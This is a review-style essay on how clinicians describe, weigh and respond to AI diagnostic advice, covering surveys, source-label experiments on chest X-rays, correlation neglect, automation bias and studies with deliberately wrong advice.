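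In this study, "additional evidence" seems to mean something like an opinion that clinicians handled as a reading, so it doesn't fit either category. Sivaraman and colleagues want AI to become more like a reading. They propose that developers and medical experts validate specific recommendations for specific kinds of patients, so that clinicians don't have to judge for themselves when to believe a general-purpose agent.

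### What the surveys add

Surveys reach far more clinicians, but their questions are usually too broad to show whether clinicians treat AI as a tool or an adviser. City News Service's *Rx for Medical AI* describes the largest recent example, a survey of 5,000 doctors in more than 360 Chinese cities. In that survey, 83% agreed that AI is a powerful assistant but wanted doctors to keep the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment.

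Neither half of that statement shows whether doctors see AI as a tool or as an adviser. An assistant might be software or a junior doctor. Doctors could also keep the final decision under either view, because a GP who asks a urologist for advice normally still decides what to do next. If the researchers put both halves to doctors as a single statement, we also can't tell from the 83% how many would have agreed with each half alone.

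The survey was run on Gooddr, a Chinese platform for physicians. The survey team has published two conference abstracts, neither of which includes the 83% figure. In one of them, *AI Adoption and Sentiment Among Chinese Physicians*, Li, Wang and Zhou report that 60% of the doctors used Chinese platforms such as the chatbots DeepSeek and Doubao, 23% used ChatGPT, and 56% used AI primarily to look up information. Many of the doctors who called AI an assistant may therefore have been thinking of something more like a search engine than a diagnostician.

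Some doctors used AI for more than looking things up. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Real-World Clinical Practice and Evidence Generation* (Li, Wang and Zhou) describes 4,246 doctors in the survey who actively used AI. About half of them named data from routine care as one of their two main areas of use, and 51% of that group, roughly 1,060 doctors or a quarter of the active users, used AI to optimise treatment plans. They could all have made the final decision themselves while letting AI shape the options they chose from.

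City News Service also reports that 97% of doctors in smaller cities were familiar with AI, compared with 89% in the largest cities. Li Zheng, the lead researcher, suggests that AI can serve as "a readily available second opinion" where specialists are scarce. If she is right, doctors with nobody to ask might use a chatbot as an adviser, while those in teaching hospitals might use the same one to save time. But this is her interpretation, and the familiarity figures alone can't show what doctors used AI for.

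Figures for AI use in China also vary with the question asked. City News Service reports that 91% of doctors had used AI tools or were familiar with them. Caixin's *Chinese Doctors Outpace Global Peers in AI Adoption Amid Trust Concerns* (2026) cites a report from the publisher Elsevier that found more than half of clinical professionals in China used AI in their daily work. Doctors who have tried a chatbot once may mean something quite different by "assistant" than doctors who use one every day.

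Other surveys similarly don't show whether clinicians treat AI as a tool or as an adviser. Medical Economics' *How physicians are really using AI in 2025* (2025) summarizes a survey by the company HealthLink Dimensions as showing that most physicians see AI as "a helpful assistant, not a replacement", although 41% of the physicians surveyed used no AI tools. At Emory, 54% of respondents called AI "helpful but supplementary" and 23% called it "transformative and essential". These answers describe how important AI is, and a clinician could say the same about a blood test or a consultant.

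### Why clinicians might say "tool"

Interviewees tend to borrow the interviewer's vocabulary, so even a clinician who thinks of the software as a colleague would probably call it a tool when asked about an "AI tool". Sivaraman and colleagues introduced their system to clinicians as "a tool", and the melanoma researchers' interview guide covered decision-making with "AI tools". Elsevier uses similar language when presenting survey results. In *How AI is revolutionizing clinician workflows*, Evans (2025) writes for the company that AI is becoming a crucial part of the clinician's "toolkit".

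Researchers can also push clinicians towards treating AI as a colleague. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of clinical cases, some by LLMs and some by human physicians, using the same criteria for both. This is a sensible way to learn what physicians value in clinical reasoning, but it makes them assess the LLM as they would a fellow doctor, whether or not they think of it as one.

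Clinicians also have professional reasons to prefer the word "tool". Calling AI a tool lets a doctor say she uses it without implying that she needs its opinion. The melanoma clinicians took great pride in their clinical judgement, and one GP worried that AI could become "an excuse for not becoming an expert yourself". In the sepsis study, clinicians stressed that they could gather better information at the bedside than the AI had. Sivaraman and colleagues think this reinforced the clinicians' identity as expert decision-makers.

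This pressure has limits, because doctors routinely ask each other for second opinions without embarrassment. It may be strongest when an interviewer asks who makes the decisions, since few doctors would say they let software make their diagnoses, even if they sometimes did.

Many participants in these studies also had little experience of using AI to describe. At Emory, 35 of the 57 survey respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. Most of the clinicians in Rai and colleagues' study were considering technology they might use in future, and the sepsis clinicians had used AI for only three decisions. The melanoma interviews deserve more weight on this point because most of those clinicians had seen such software judge real or test cases both correctly and incorrectly.

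### From descriptions to decisions

The sepsis study is unusual in recording both what clinicians said about an AI and which treatments they chose. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when its recommendation came with a chart of the measurements behind it than when it came as text alone. But the format did not noticeably change how often they chose the same treatment as the AI. They did so about 42% of the time with either format, and would have done so 33% of the time without seeing the recommendation.

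When clinicians are compared with one another, however, the negotiators' opinions of the AI match their behaviour. They rated it as more useful and let it influence half their decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers judged influence mostly from what clinicians said while thinking aloud. A clinician who was swayed by the AI without realising it would have been placed in the "ignore" group.

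Participants' choices hint that this may have happened. They matched the majority choice of the senior physicians 63% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw a recommendation. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it may be chance. Participants fully followed the AI in only 6 of the 36 decisions that departed from the majority, so if the difference is real, AI moved some of them away from the usual treatment without leading them to fully adopt its recommendation.

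Clinicians also seem more willing to report over-reliance in others than in themselves. Three experienced melanographers said that newer staff relied on AI or could easily come to. One of the three said she used it almost entirely to reinforce decisions she had already made. That may be accurate, but nobody compared her decisions with and without AI. Another melanographer, however, said "I think I rely on it," adding that she had relied on it most when she started and still did to some extent.

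In one trial, doctors thanked and praised a chatbot, which is more sociable than the word "tool" would suggest. But neither politeness towards an AI nor calling it a tool is a good guide to how much clinicians rely on it.

Doctors probably do keep the final decision in most of these settings, but we can infer little from that about how much AI affects it. EMARKETER's *Healthcare professionals are leaning into AI use for treatment advice* describes a small 2025 poll of 100 healthcare professionals, in which 86% said that AI affected their treatment decisions, although 39% called the effect slight. Those figures depend on respondents noticing the effect. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, radiologists made every final rating themselves, but wrong AI suggestions still misled them.

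## Whether the same advice counts for less when it is said to come from AI

The wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment might have misled the radiologists just as badly if they had come from a colleague. To test whether clinicians discount advice because it comes from AI, other researchers have given them identical advice and changed only its stated source.

### Changing only the label

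Suppose a researcher writes a note that interprets the 62-year-old man's scan and recommends a biopsy, and sends it to several hundred GPs. She tells a random half that a urologist wrote it and the other half that an AI system did. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in experience, caution and attitudes to computers. If fewer GPs in the AI group arrange the biopsy, and the gap is too large to be chance, the label caused it.

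Comparing a real urologist with a real chatbot would be more realistic, but the results would be harder to interpret. The chatbot might write longer answers, give more reasons or be right more often, and any of these could change what the GPs did.

A GP who reads the label "AI" may also infer that the advice is less accurate, that it draws on thousands of earlier scans, or that nobody will answer for a mistake. An experimenter can rule out the belief about lower accuracy by telling both groups that their source performs as well as an expert. If GPs still gave less weight to the AI advice, they would be doing so for some reason other than its error rate. Even if they weighted both sources equally, they might still discount AI advice in their own clinics, where nobody has assured them that it is accurate.

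### The chest X-ray experiment

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) used this design with 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians in the United States and Canada. The other physicians, 80 in internal medicine and 47 in emergency medicine, work in fields where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Most participants were early in their careers, and 72% were aged 25 to 34.

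Each physician assessed eight cases online, each with a chest X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice that listed findings and gave a main diagnosis. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, "an experienced radiologist". They described both sources as performing on par with experts. In fact, human experts had prepared all of the advice. Each physician saw only one label, because the researchers thought that people who saw both might adjust their ratings to fit what they already believed about AI.

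Each physician received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, with the wrong ones chosen at random. The wrong diagnoses came with plausible supporting findings, as a colleague's mistaken report usually would. Physicians rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. They also either accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and gave their own.

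| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in rating when the label was AI | 0.53 points | 0.22 points (not significant) |
| Fall in rating when the advice was wrong | 1.00 point | 0.40 points |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Got all eight cases right | 13% | 4% |

Radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed it came from AI, but labelling it as AI advice made no detectable difference to how accurately they or the other physicians diagnosed. Whether the advice was right made a large difference. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate when it was wrong than when it was right, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate.

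These figures imply that radiologists accepted about 90% of the correct diagnoses and half of the wrong ones. The other physicians accepted about 75% of the correct diagnoses and 62% of the wrong ones, so they were only a little better than chance at recognising bad advice.

### How much the result can bear

Gaube and colleagues measured accuracy in an unusual way in this experiment, counting any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, whatever the physician proposed instead. Their measure therefore shows whether physicians accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, but not always whether they reached the right diagnosis.

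The researchers also didn't ask participants for a diagnosis before showing them the advice, so the experiment can't show whether participants followed the advice or would have reached the same diagnosis without it, or how many errors the advice caused. This problem affects both labels equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. The radiologists made 276 decisions about wrong advice, roughly 138 under each label, so a gap of up to about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment is still strong evidence against the idea that radiologists catch an AI's mistakes but accept a colleague's.

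The contrast between the specialties is uncertain too. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed an aversion to AI in their ratings, but they analysed the two groups separately. Given the margins of error they report, chance could easily produce the difference between a fall of 0.53 points and a fall of 0.22 points.

Dr Johnson was also unlike most colleagues, because physicians couldn't question him the way a GP could question a urologist, and his advice was already on the screen when they opened the case. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before they consult each other. The human label may have had little effect because the experiment removed most of what makes a colleague different from software.

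### Why opinions and decisions came apart

The radiologists' ratings clearly failed to predict their decisions. Gaube and colleagues offer three possible reasons. A half-point difference in opinion may be too small to change a diagnosis. The ratings may not have captured what the radiologists really thought. Or the radiologists may have answered as they felt a radiologist should.

Professional image could well matter here, since doctors also judge each other for using AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 practising clinicians to rate a fictional physician. Depending on the version they read, the physician used no generative AI, relied mainly on it to reach a decision, or used it to verify one. The study varied how the physician used AI rather than where the advice was said to come from, so it can show what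 doctors may want to be seen doing, but not how much they would let the advice change their own decisions.

Another possibility is that physicians think about the source when asked "How much do you trust CHEST-AI?" but about the X-ray when asked "Do you agree with this diagnosis?" Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored physicians to a diagnosis and led them to search for features that fitted it. For example, a physician who had just read that there was a mass near the heart would look for one on the X-ray. This anchoring would work the same way whoever had supplied the diagnosis.

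### When the advice was always right

Two years later the team collected data for a second experiment with the same X-rays and the same two labels, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. This time all the advice was correct. In half of each physician's cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers analysed six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and had no such area, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

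Physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from AI. Across the whole sample, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high with the AI label (odds ratio 2.1, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). The difference in accuracy was small, about 3 percentage points for radiologists and 4 for the other physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

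The doubled odds (an odds ratio of 2.1) also apply only to X-rays without arrows, because the researchers' statistical model allowed the AI label to have a different effect when arrows were present. With arrows, the odds ratio in the same model is about 1.2. The difference between the two could be due to chance, but the benefit of an AI label is less certain than the overall result suggests.

A more basic problem with calling this a benefit is that the advice was always right, so being accurate meant agreeing with it. The AI label may have made physicians more willing to accept good advice, or more willing to accept any advice. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations only by including some wrong advice.

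The arrows had a clearer effect on the physicians who weren't radiologists, raising their accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. Radiologists' accuracy rose by about 3 points, which could be chance, although the arrows seemed to help them more in the hardest case. With arrows and the AI label, the non-radiologists reached 87%, close to the 88% that radiologists reached when they had no arrows and thought the advice came from Dr Johnson. Many hospitals have no radiologist on duty at night, so this kind of help could matter to emergency doctors.

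Other kinds of explanation may have less effect. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion did not significantly increase doctors' adherence compared with the suggestion alone. The explanation showed which variables had influenced the AI, and several doctors commented that these did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor can check an arrow against the image it points to, but a list of influential variables gives her little to check.

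### Appreciation, aversion and expertise

Some research on advice has found algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over an algorithm's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm. According to Gaube and colleagues' summary of that work, this preference was weaker among people who knew a lot about the subject.

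Expertise could have this effect because experts can compare the algorithm's judgement with their own. A GP who can't read a prostate MRI has little reason to resist software that can, whereas a radiologist has already formed a view of the scan. But a confident expert should be harder to persuade whoever gives the advice. There must be a further reason for her to discount an algorithm in particular, such as professional pride or a belief that software misses things that trained people notice.

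The ratings in the first X-ray experiment loosely fit this pattern, because the radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI and the less expert physicians didn't clearly do so. Their decisions don't fit it, since neither group followed one source more than the other. The second experiment doesn't fit it either, because the label made almost no difference to how either group rated the advice. Gaube and colleagues, however, write in their abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher. Radiologists were also slightly more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labelled as AI, by about a third of a point out of seven.

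The researchers suggest that radiologists may have assumed that an AI examines an X-ray differently from a person and perhaps has information they lack. Its agreement would then count for more than another radiologist's, much as a clinician might value a second test that measures something new. That assumption would be wrong here, because the same human experts wrote the advice under both labels.

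The radiologists' dislike of AI may have disappeared in the second experiment because, unlike the first, it included no wrong diagnoses. To check this, Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, the only kind that appeared in both experiments. The average rating for Dr Johnson's advice was almost the same in each (5.28 and 5.26), but the average for CHEST-AI's was 4.96 in the experiment with errors and 5.28 in the one without. This is consistent with physicians forgiving a colleague's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

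That explanation would also account for the difference between specialties in the first experiment. Nobody told the physicians which diagnoses were wrong, so only those who noticed an error could hold it against the AI, and radiologists noticed more of them. But the two experiments had different participants and took place two years apart, so something else may have changed. Physicians' self-reported attitudes to AI and knowledge of it did not explain the difference. The first experiment presented cases in random order, so its data could provide a better test. If errors were responsible, radiologists should have started rating CHEST-AI's advice lower only after they had seen a wrong diagnosis.

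### Advice from a consultation

A specialist advising a GP about a patient usually gives reasons, alternatives and a plan, so the GP has more to dispute than in a short X-ray reading. A science-news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), describes a randomised study of such advice among internal medicine faculty (physicians with academic posts). They rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from.

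A news report is weaker evidence than the research it describes, so this finding deserves less weight than the X-ray experiments for now. It is consistent with their main finding that physicians' decisions depend little on the label. Unlike in the first X-ray experiment, the physicians' ratings were also equal. The result would be reassuring if physicians adopted good recommendations and rejected bad ones under both labels, but worrying if they adopted nearly everything, as many did in the first X-ray experiment.

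Mayo Clinic's *AI eConsults with General eConsults within DOM* compares AI-generated recommendation notes with notes from ordinary electronic consultations for patients in general internal medicine. The study has closed to new participants but lists no publications. A comparison like this can show which notes are better, whereas an experiment that changes only the label shows whether doctors would give equally good notes equal credit.

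### Judging answers without knowing the source

Chatbots have done well when clinicians don't know the source of a text and so can't be swayed by it. HealthExec's *AI outplays physicians at informing patients and feeling their pain too* describes an early example. Ayers and colleagues took about 200 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer questions from the public. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each answer preferred ChatGPT's to the doctors' almost 80% of the time.

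Blankson (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, used the same forum, with 52 physicians from several continents as judges. Each physician read three questions and, for each one, ranked answers by a verified doctor, GPT-4.0 and Meta AI from 1 (best) to 3. GPT-4.0 had an average rank of 1.63, Meta AI 1.83 and the doctors 2.53. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.0's answer beat the doctor's 78% of the time.

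The survey is weak evidence about whether chatbots give better advice than specialists, because the doctors wrote their answers for strangers on Reddit in their spare time, not as consultation notes. The surveyed physicians also knew from the invitation that the survey compared doctors with AI, and some may have guessed which answers were which. Still, the survey shows that physicians can prefer an AI's answer to a doctor's when nobody tells them which is which. If they liked the AI's answers less after learning the source, the label would be the cause.

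Nobody in that survey saw the answers labelled with their sources. In another small project, physicians first rated answers to real clinical questions that they knew came from an LLM, then rated a mixture of LLM and human answers without being told which were which. Their satisfaction was similar in both stages. But the two stages used different sets of answers, so a difference in quality could have hidden a penalty for the AI label.

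A study can avoid this by varying the true source and the label separately. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) did so with readers of health information, not with clinicians making decisions. The table gives the average trust scores.

| | Label: human professional | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by an LLM | 3.92 | 3.78 |

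People trusted the LLM's answers more than the human ones, and trusted either less when it was labelled as AI. Changing the actual author moved average trust by about 0.24 points and changing the label moved it by about 0.13, although the researchers suggest that the label may matter more than the source. People still trusted correctly labelled LLM answers more than correctly labelled human ones.

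A label can also affect what people think of advice more than what they would do with it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people read health advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice, after adjusting for other factors, and about 1% in whether they thought the person in the scenario should follow it. The participants weren't treating patients, but the difference resembles the one between the radiologists' ratings and their diagnoses.

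### What equal adoption could mean

If further research confirms that physicians adopt advice equally often under either label, there could be several explanations. Physicians might treat AI as a colleague, or they might treat a colleague as they treat AI, taking a specialist's written recommendation as one more piece of information, like a PSA result. They might also pay little attention to the source because the content persuades them. A rising PSA and a suspicious region on the scan are reasons for a biopsy, whoever wrote the note. Some physicians may also have missed the label or disbelieved it, which researchers could check by asking them at the end of the experiment.

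An adoption rate can hide a difference in how much the two sources count. Say a GP puts the chance of cancer at 30%, reads advice that puts it at 70%, and orders a biopsy for any patient above 35%. If the advice comes from a urologist, she moves to 60%. If it comes from AI, she moves to 40%. She orders the biopsy both times, so the adoption rates are identical. Weight of advice measures how far she moves toward the advice, as a share of the gap between it and her first estimate. It is 0.75 for the urologist and 0.25 for the AI. An experimenter can detect this difference only by asking for her estimate before and after the advice.

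Even if physicians gave equal weight to the same advice from an AI and from a person, that wouldn't show whether they see the AI as a tool or an adviser. To find out, an experimenter would need to observe what physicians do between reading the advice and deciding. The experimenter could let each physician request one more thing before deciding, such as the source's error rate in similar patients, a chance to question its reasoning, or a closer look at the scan. Some physicians could also receive only the conclusion, without findings or reasons, to test whether the source label matters more when there is less content to judge.

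| Explanation of equal adoption | What physicians would mostly ask for | If only the bare conclusion remained |
|---|---|---|
| They treat AI as a colleague | A chance to question the reasoning, under both labels | The label would still matter little |
| They treat both as information | The error rate or another test, under both labels | The label would still matter little |
| The content outweighs the source | A closer look at the scan, to check the stated findings | The label would start to matter |

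The requests would differ in degree, because a sensible GP also wants to know how often her urologist is wrong. Interpreting them would require a third group of physicians who receive the same conclusion from something everyone regards as an instrument, such as an equally accurate laboratory test. If physicians questioned the AI about as often as they questioned the specialist, and much more often than they tried to question the test, that would be good evidence that they saw the AI as an adviser. Neither X-ray experiment had such a group. Physicians accepted CHEST-AI's diagnoses about as often as Dr Johnson's, but they might have accepted a laboratory test's just as often.

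## How clinicians weigh AI advice and respond to its errors

A doctor who treats an AI's recommendation as separate evidence may count the same information twice, as in the sepsis example. She can therefore give the recommendation the wrong weight even if she knows exactly how often the AI is wrong.

### Why a second reading may add nothing

Suppose 1,000 men have prostate scans and 100 of them have cancer, so the odds of cancer are 1 to 9. A radiologist and an AI system both read every scan. Each flags 60% of the men who have cancer and 10% of the men who don't, so a flag is six times as likely in a man with cancer as in a man without it. Multiplying the odds of cancer by this figure, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after a flag.

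On her own, the radiologist flags 60 men with cancer and 90 without, so a man she flags has a 40% chance of cancer. How much the AI's flag should raise that chance depends on how much its reading overlaps with hers.

If the two readings are independent, the AI also flags 36 of the radiologist's 60 men with cancer (60%) and 9 of her 90 men without it (10%). Of the 45 men both flag, 36 have cancer, so the chance of cancer is 80%. (The odds are 1/9 × 6 × 6, or 4 to 1.) But if the AI responds to exactly the same cues as the radiologist, it flags the same 150 men, so its agreement adds no information and the chance of cancer is still 40%.

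A radiologist who treats this overlapping reader as independent will put the chance of cancer at 80% when it is 40%. She will expect 120 of the 150 men to have cancer, but only 60 will. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Most real cases probably fall between full independence and complete overlap, because the software may respond to the same dark patch as the radiologist and also to a texture too faint for her to see. If, among the men she has already flagged, the AI is twice as likely to flag those with cancer as those without, the odds of cancer become 12 to 9, or a 57% chance.

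The right figure depends on where the AI's information comes from, whether the clinician calls it a tool or an adviser. But the category may affect what she assumes. If she thinks of the AI as a tool, she may treat its score as a new measurement, like a PSA result. If she thinks of it as an adviser, she may remember that its score comes from the same scan she read. She may also forget this, since agreement between two colleagues who have looked at the same scan can seem like stronger evidence than it is.

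### Measuring how far clinicians move

Researchers often measure the influence of advice with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it.

The formula doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. It also works badly when two readers agree. In the example above, the radiologist and the AI would each give a flagged man a 40% chance of cancer, so the denominator is zero and the weight can't be calculated. Yet if their readings are independent, she should raise her estimate to 80%.

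In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) collect the formulas researchers have used to measure AI's influence and argue that agreement with AI is a poor guide to it. The formulas most useful for the clinical studies follow.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of final decisions that match the AI's | Whether the clinician would have agreed anyway |
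| Switching | Share of initial disagreements in which the clinician changes to the AI's answer | Whether the AI was right |
| Weight of advice | Share of the distance to the advice that the clinician moves | Whether the AI was right |
| Relative AI reliance | Share of cases corrected, when the clinician starts wrong and the AI is right | What she does when the AI is wrong |
| Relative self-reliance | Share of correct answers kept, when the clinician starts right and the AI is wrong | What she does when the AI is right |

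Appropriate reliance requires high scores on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A clinician who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse.

### How radiologists combine AI with their own reading

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first released in 2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists make the mistake in the worked example. Their 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, they gave the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

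The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and without AI, so the researchers could measure how much the AI changed their answers. Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the combined judgement of five chest specialists. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists, who could be wrong.

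Judged against the specialists' verdicts, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between those and their own shrank by 18.3%, but they did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, which the AI never used, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI improved the performance of radiologists who were unsure and worsened that of radiologists who were confident that an abnormality was absent. It helped when its predicted probability of an abnormality was close to zero and hurt performance when that probability was in the middle of the range. A perfect reasoner would not show this pattern, because she would recognize when an uncertain prediction added no new information.

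Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with an equation that gives one weight to the radiologist's evidence and another to the AI's:

log(final odds) = d × log(odds from her own reading) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's reading)

A radiologist who reasons perfectly sets both weights to 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that covers only what the AI's reading adds to her own. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" more narrowly than usual, to mean that b is larger than d. They call it automation neglect if b is smaller. Whatever her weights, a radiologist may also use the likelihood ratio that would be correct if she hadn't seen the X-ray herself. This error, which they call signal dependence neglect, turns 40% into 80% in the worked example.

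In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight (automation neglect) and treated its reading as independent of theirs (signal dependence neglect). These errors cancel out only by chance. Suppose the radiologist in the worked example gives the AI half its proper weight, so that b is 0.5 and d is 1. After she and the AI both flag a man, she puts his chance of cancer at 62%. That is too low if the two readings are independent and too high if they rest on the same cues.

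A radiologist who only underweights the AI's prediction makes a fairly safe mistake, because she moves in the right direction but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own can send her in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients, and she has judged a faint shadow harmless and put the chance at 5%. The AI responds to the same shadow and gives 30%. If she treats that as fresh evidence, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 17%, although she had already considered the shadow. Errors like this could explain why the AI's uncertain predictions did harm.

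The radiologists could have known about the overlap, because Agarwal and colleagues told them that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its output and tested their understanding of the instructions. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly about probabilities or misunderstood what the AI's predictions were. If they misunderstood, thinking of the AI as something like a laboratory test could be part of the reason. But the reported survey answers cover whether the AI seemed accurate and helpful, so nobody knows which radiologists thought of it that way.

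### What followed the radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, later wrote an editorial with the physician Eric Topol calling for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2025).

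A milder remedy is to show clinicians the AI's prediction only when the AI is fairly certain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this increases false negatives. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) takes a more general approach. It models a worker by how aware she is of the overlap and how much she trusts the AI, and derives when AI assistance improves her work, when it worsens it, and when the AI should decide alone.

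The radiologists saw probabilities, whereas many clinical systems give only a flag. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people respond to a recommendation that comes without a probability. They showed photographs of faces to 377 US residents, not clinicians, and asked them to estimate the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their estimates.

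People who already held a strong belief barely changed it when the AI agreed, and changed it most when the AI contradicted them. The equation that Agarwal and colleagues used instead predicts the largest changes among people whose belief is near 50%. It fitted these data less well than rules in which people move part of the way towards a belief consistent with the AI's verdict. If clinicians respond to flags in the same way, a confident clinician would give the AI's agreement very little weight, so she would be in little danger of counting the same evidence twice. The greater danger would be giving way too easily to a flag she disagrees with.

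### When the advice is wrong

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians defer to a biased AI model. According to the physician Bihorac's summary in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026), 457 clinicians from 13 US states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw systematically biased predictions than when they worked unaided.

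Showing clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to recover the loss. The arrows in Gaube and colleagues' second experiment helped some physicians, but they appeared only with correct advice. Pointing to a region may help doctors accept good advice but not recognise bad advice.

Training may not be enough to protect clinicians from AI errors either. Bihorac also describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Half of the physicians were offered sound advice in every case, while the other half were offered advice with planted errors in three cases. The first group averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and the second averaged 73.3%.

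The planted errors weren't always subtle. One patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and cited an electrical muscle test whose results the physicians had never received. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, physicians lost an average of about 23 points on each of those cases.

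All the physicians took the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. They also all had access to AI, so the gap doesn't show that bad advice left them worse off than no advice, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' result did.

Experience might protect clinicians from AI errors, but the evidence is thin. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians assessed written cases of children who might have autism. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, trainees got none of the cases right, while fully trained clinicians got two-thirds right. The published percentages imply that this comparison is based on only ten decisions, four of them by trainees. Both groups were highly confident whether or not the AI was right.

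### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors can sometimes learn from what happens to their patients that an AI was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from such outcomes. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as hardly sensitive to it.

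The classification did not predict how well the drug worked, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. A second experiment, with 118 physicians, used an ineffective drug, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Hardly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
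|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the classification when they chose whom to treat and still believed it after seeing 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug worked.

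Following the AI also distorted the evidence physicians collected. In the second experiment, physicians on average treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. They treated only 11 of the others and saw about eight recover. The recovery rate was the same in both groups, but physicians saw twice as many successes where the AI had led them to expect success. They also left few "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to notice that these patients recovered just as often without the drug.

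Vinas and colleagues accept that some deference was reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or validated. A doctor who overrides an established classification after a few surprising patients will often be wrong. This can excuse the treatment decisions better than it does the effectiveness ratings, because the physicians had seen enough to know that the useless drug wasn't helping.

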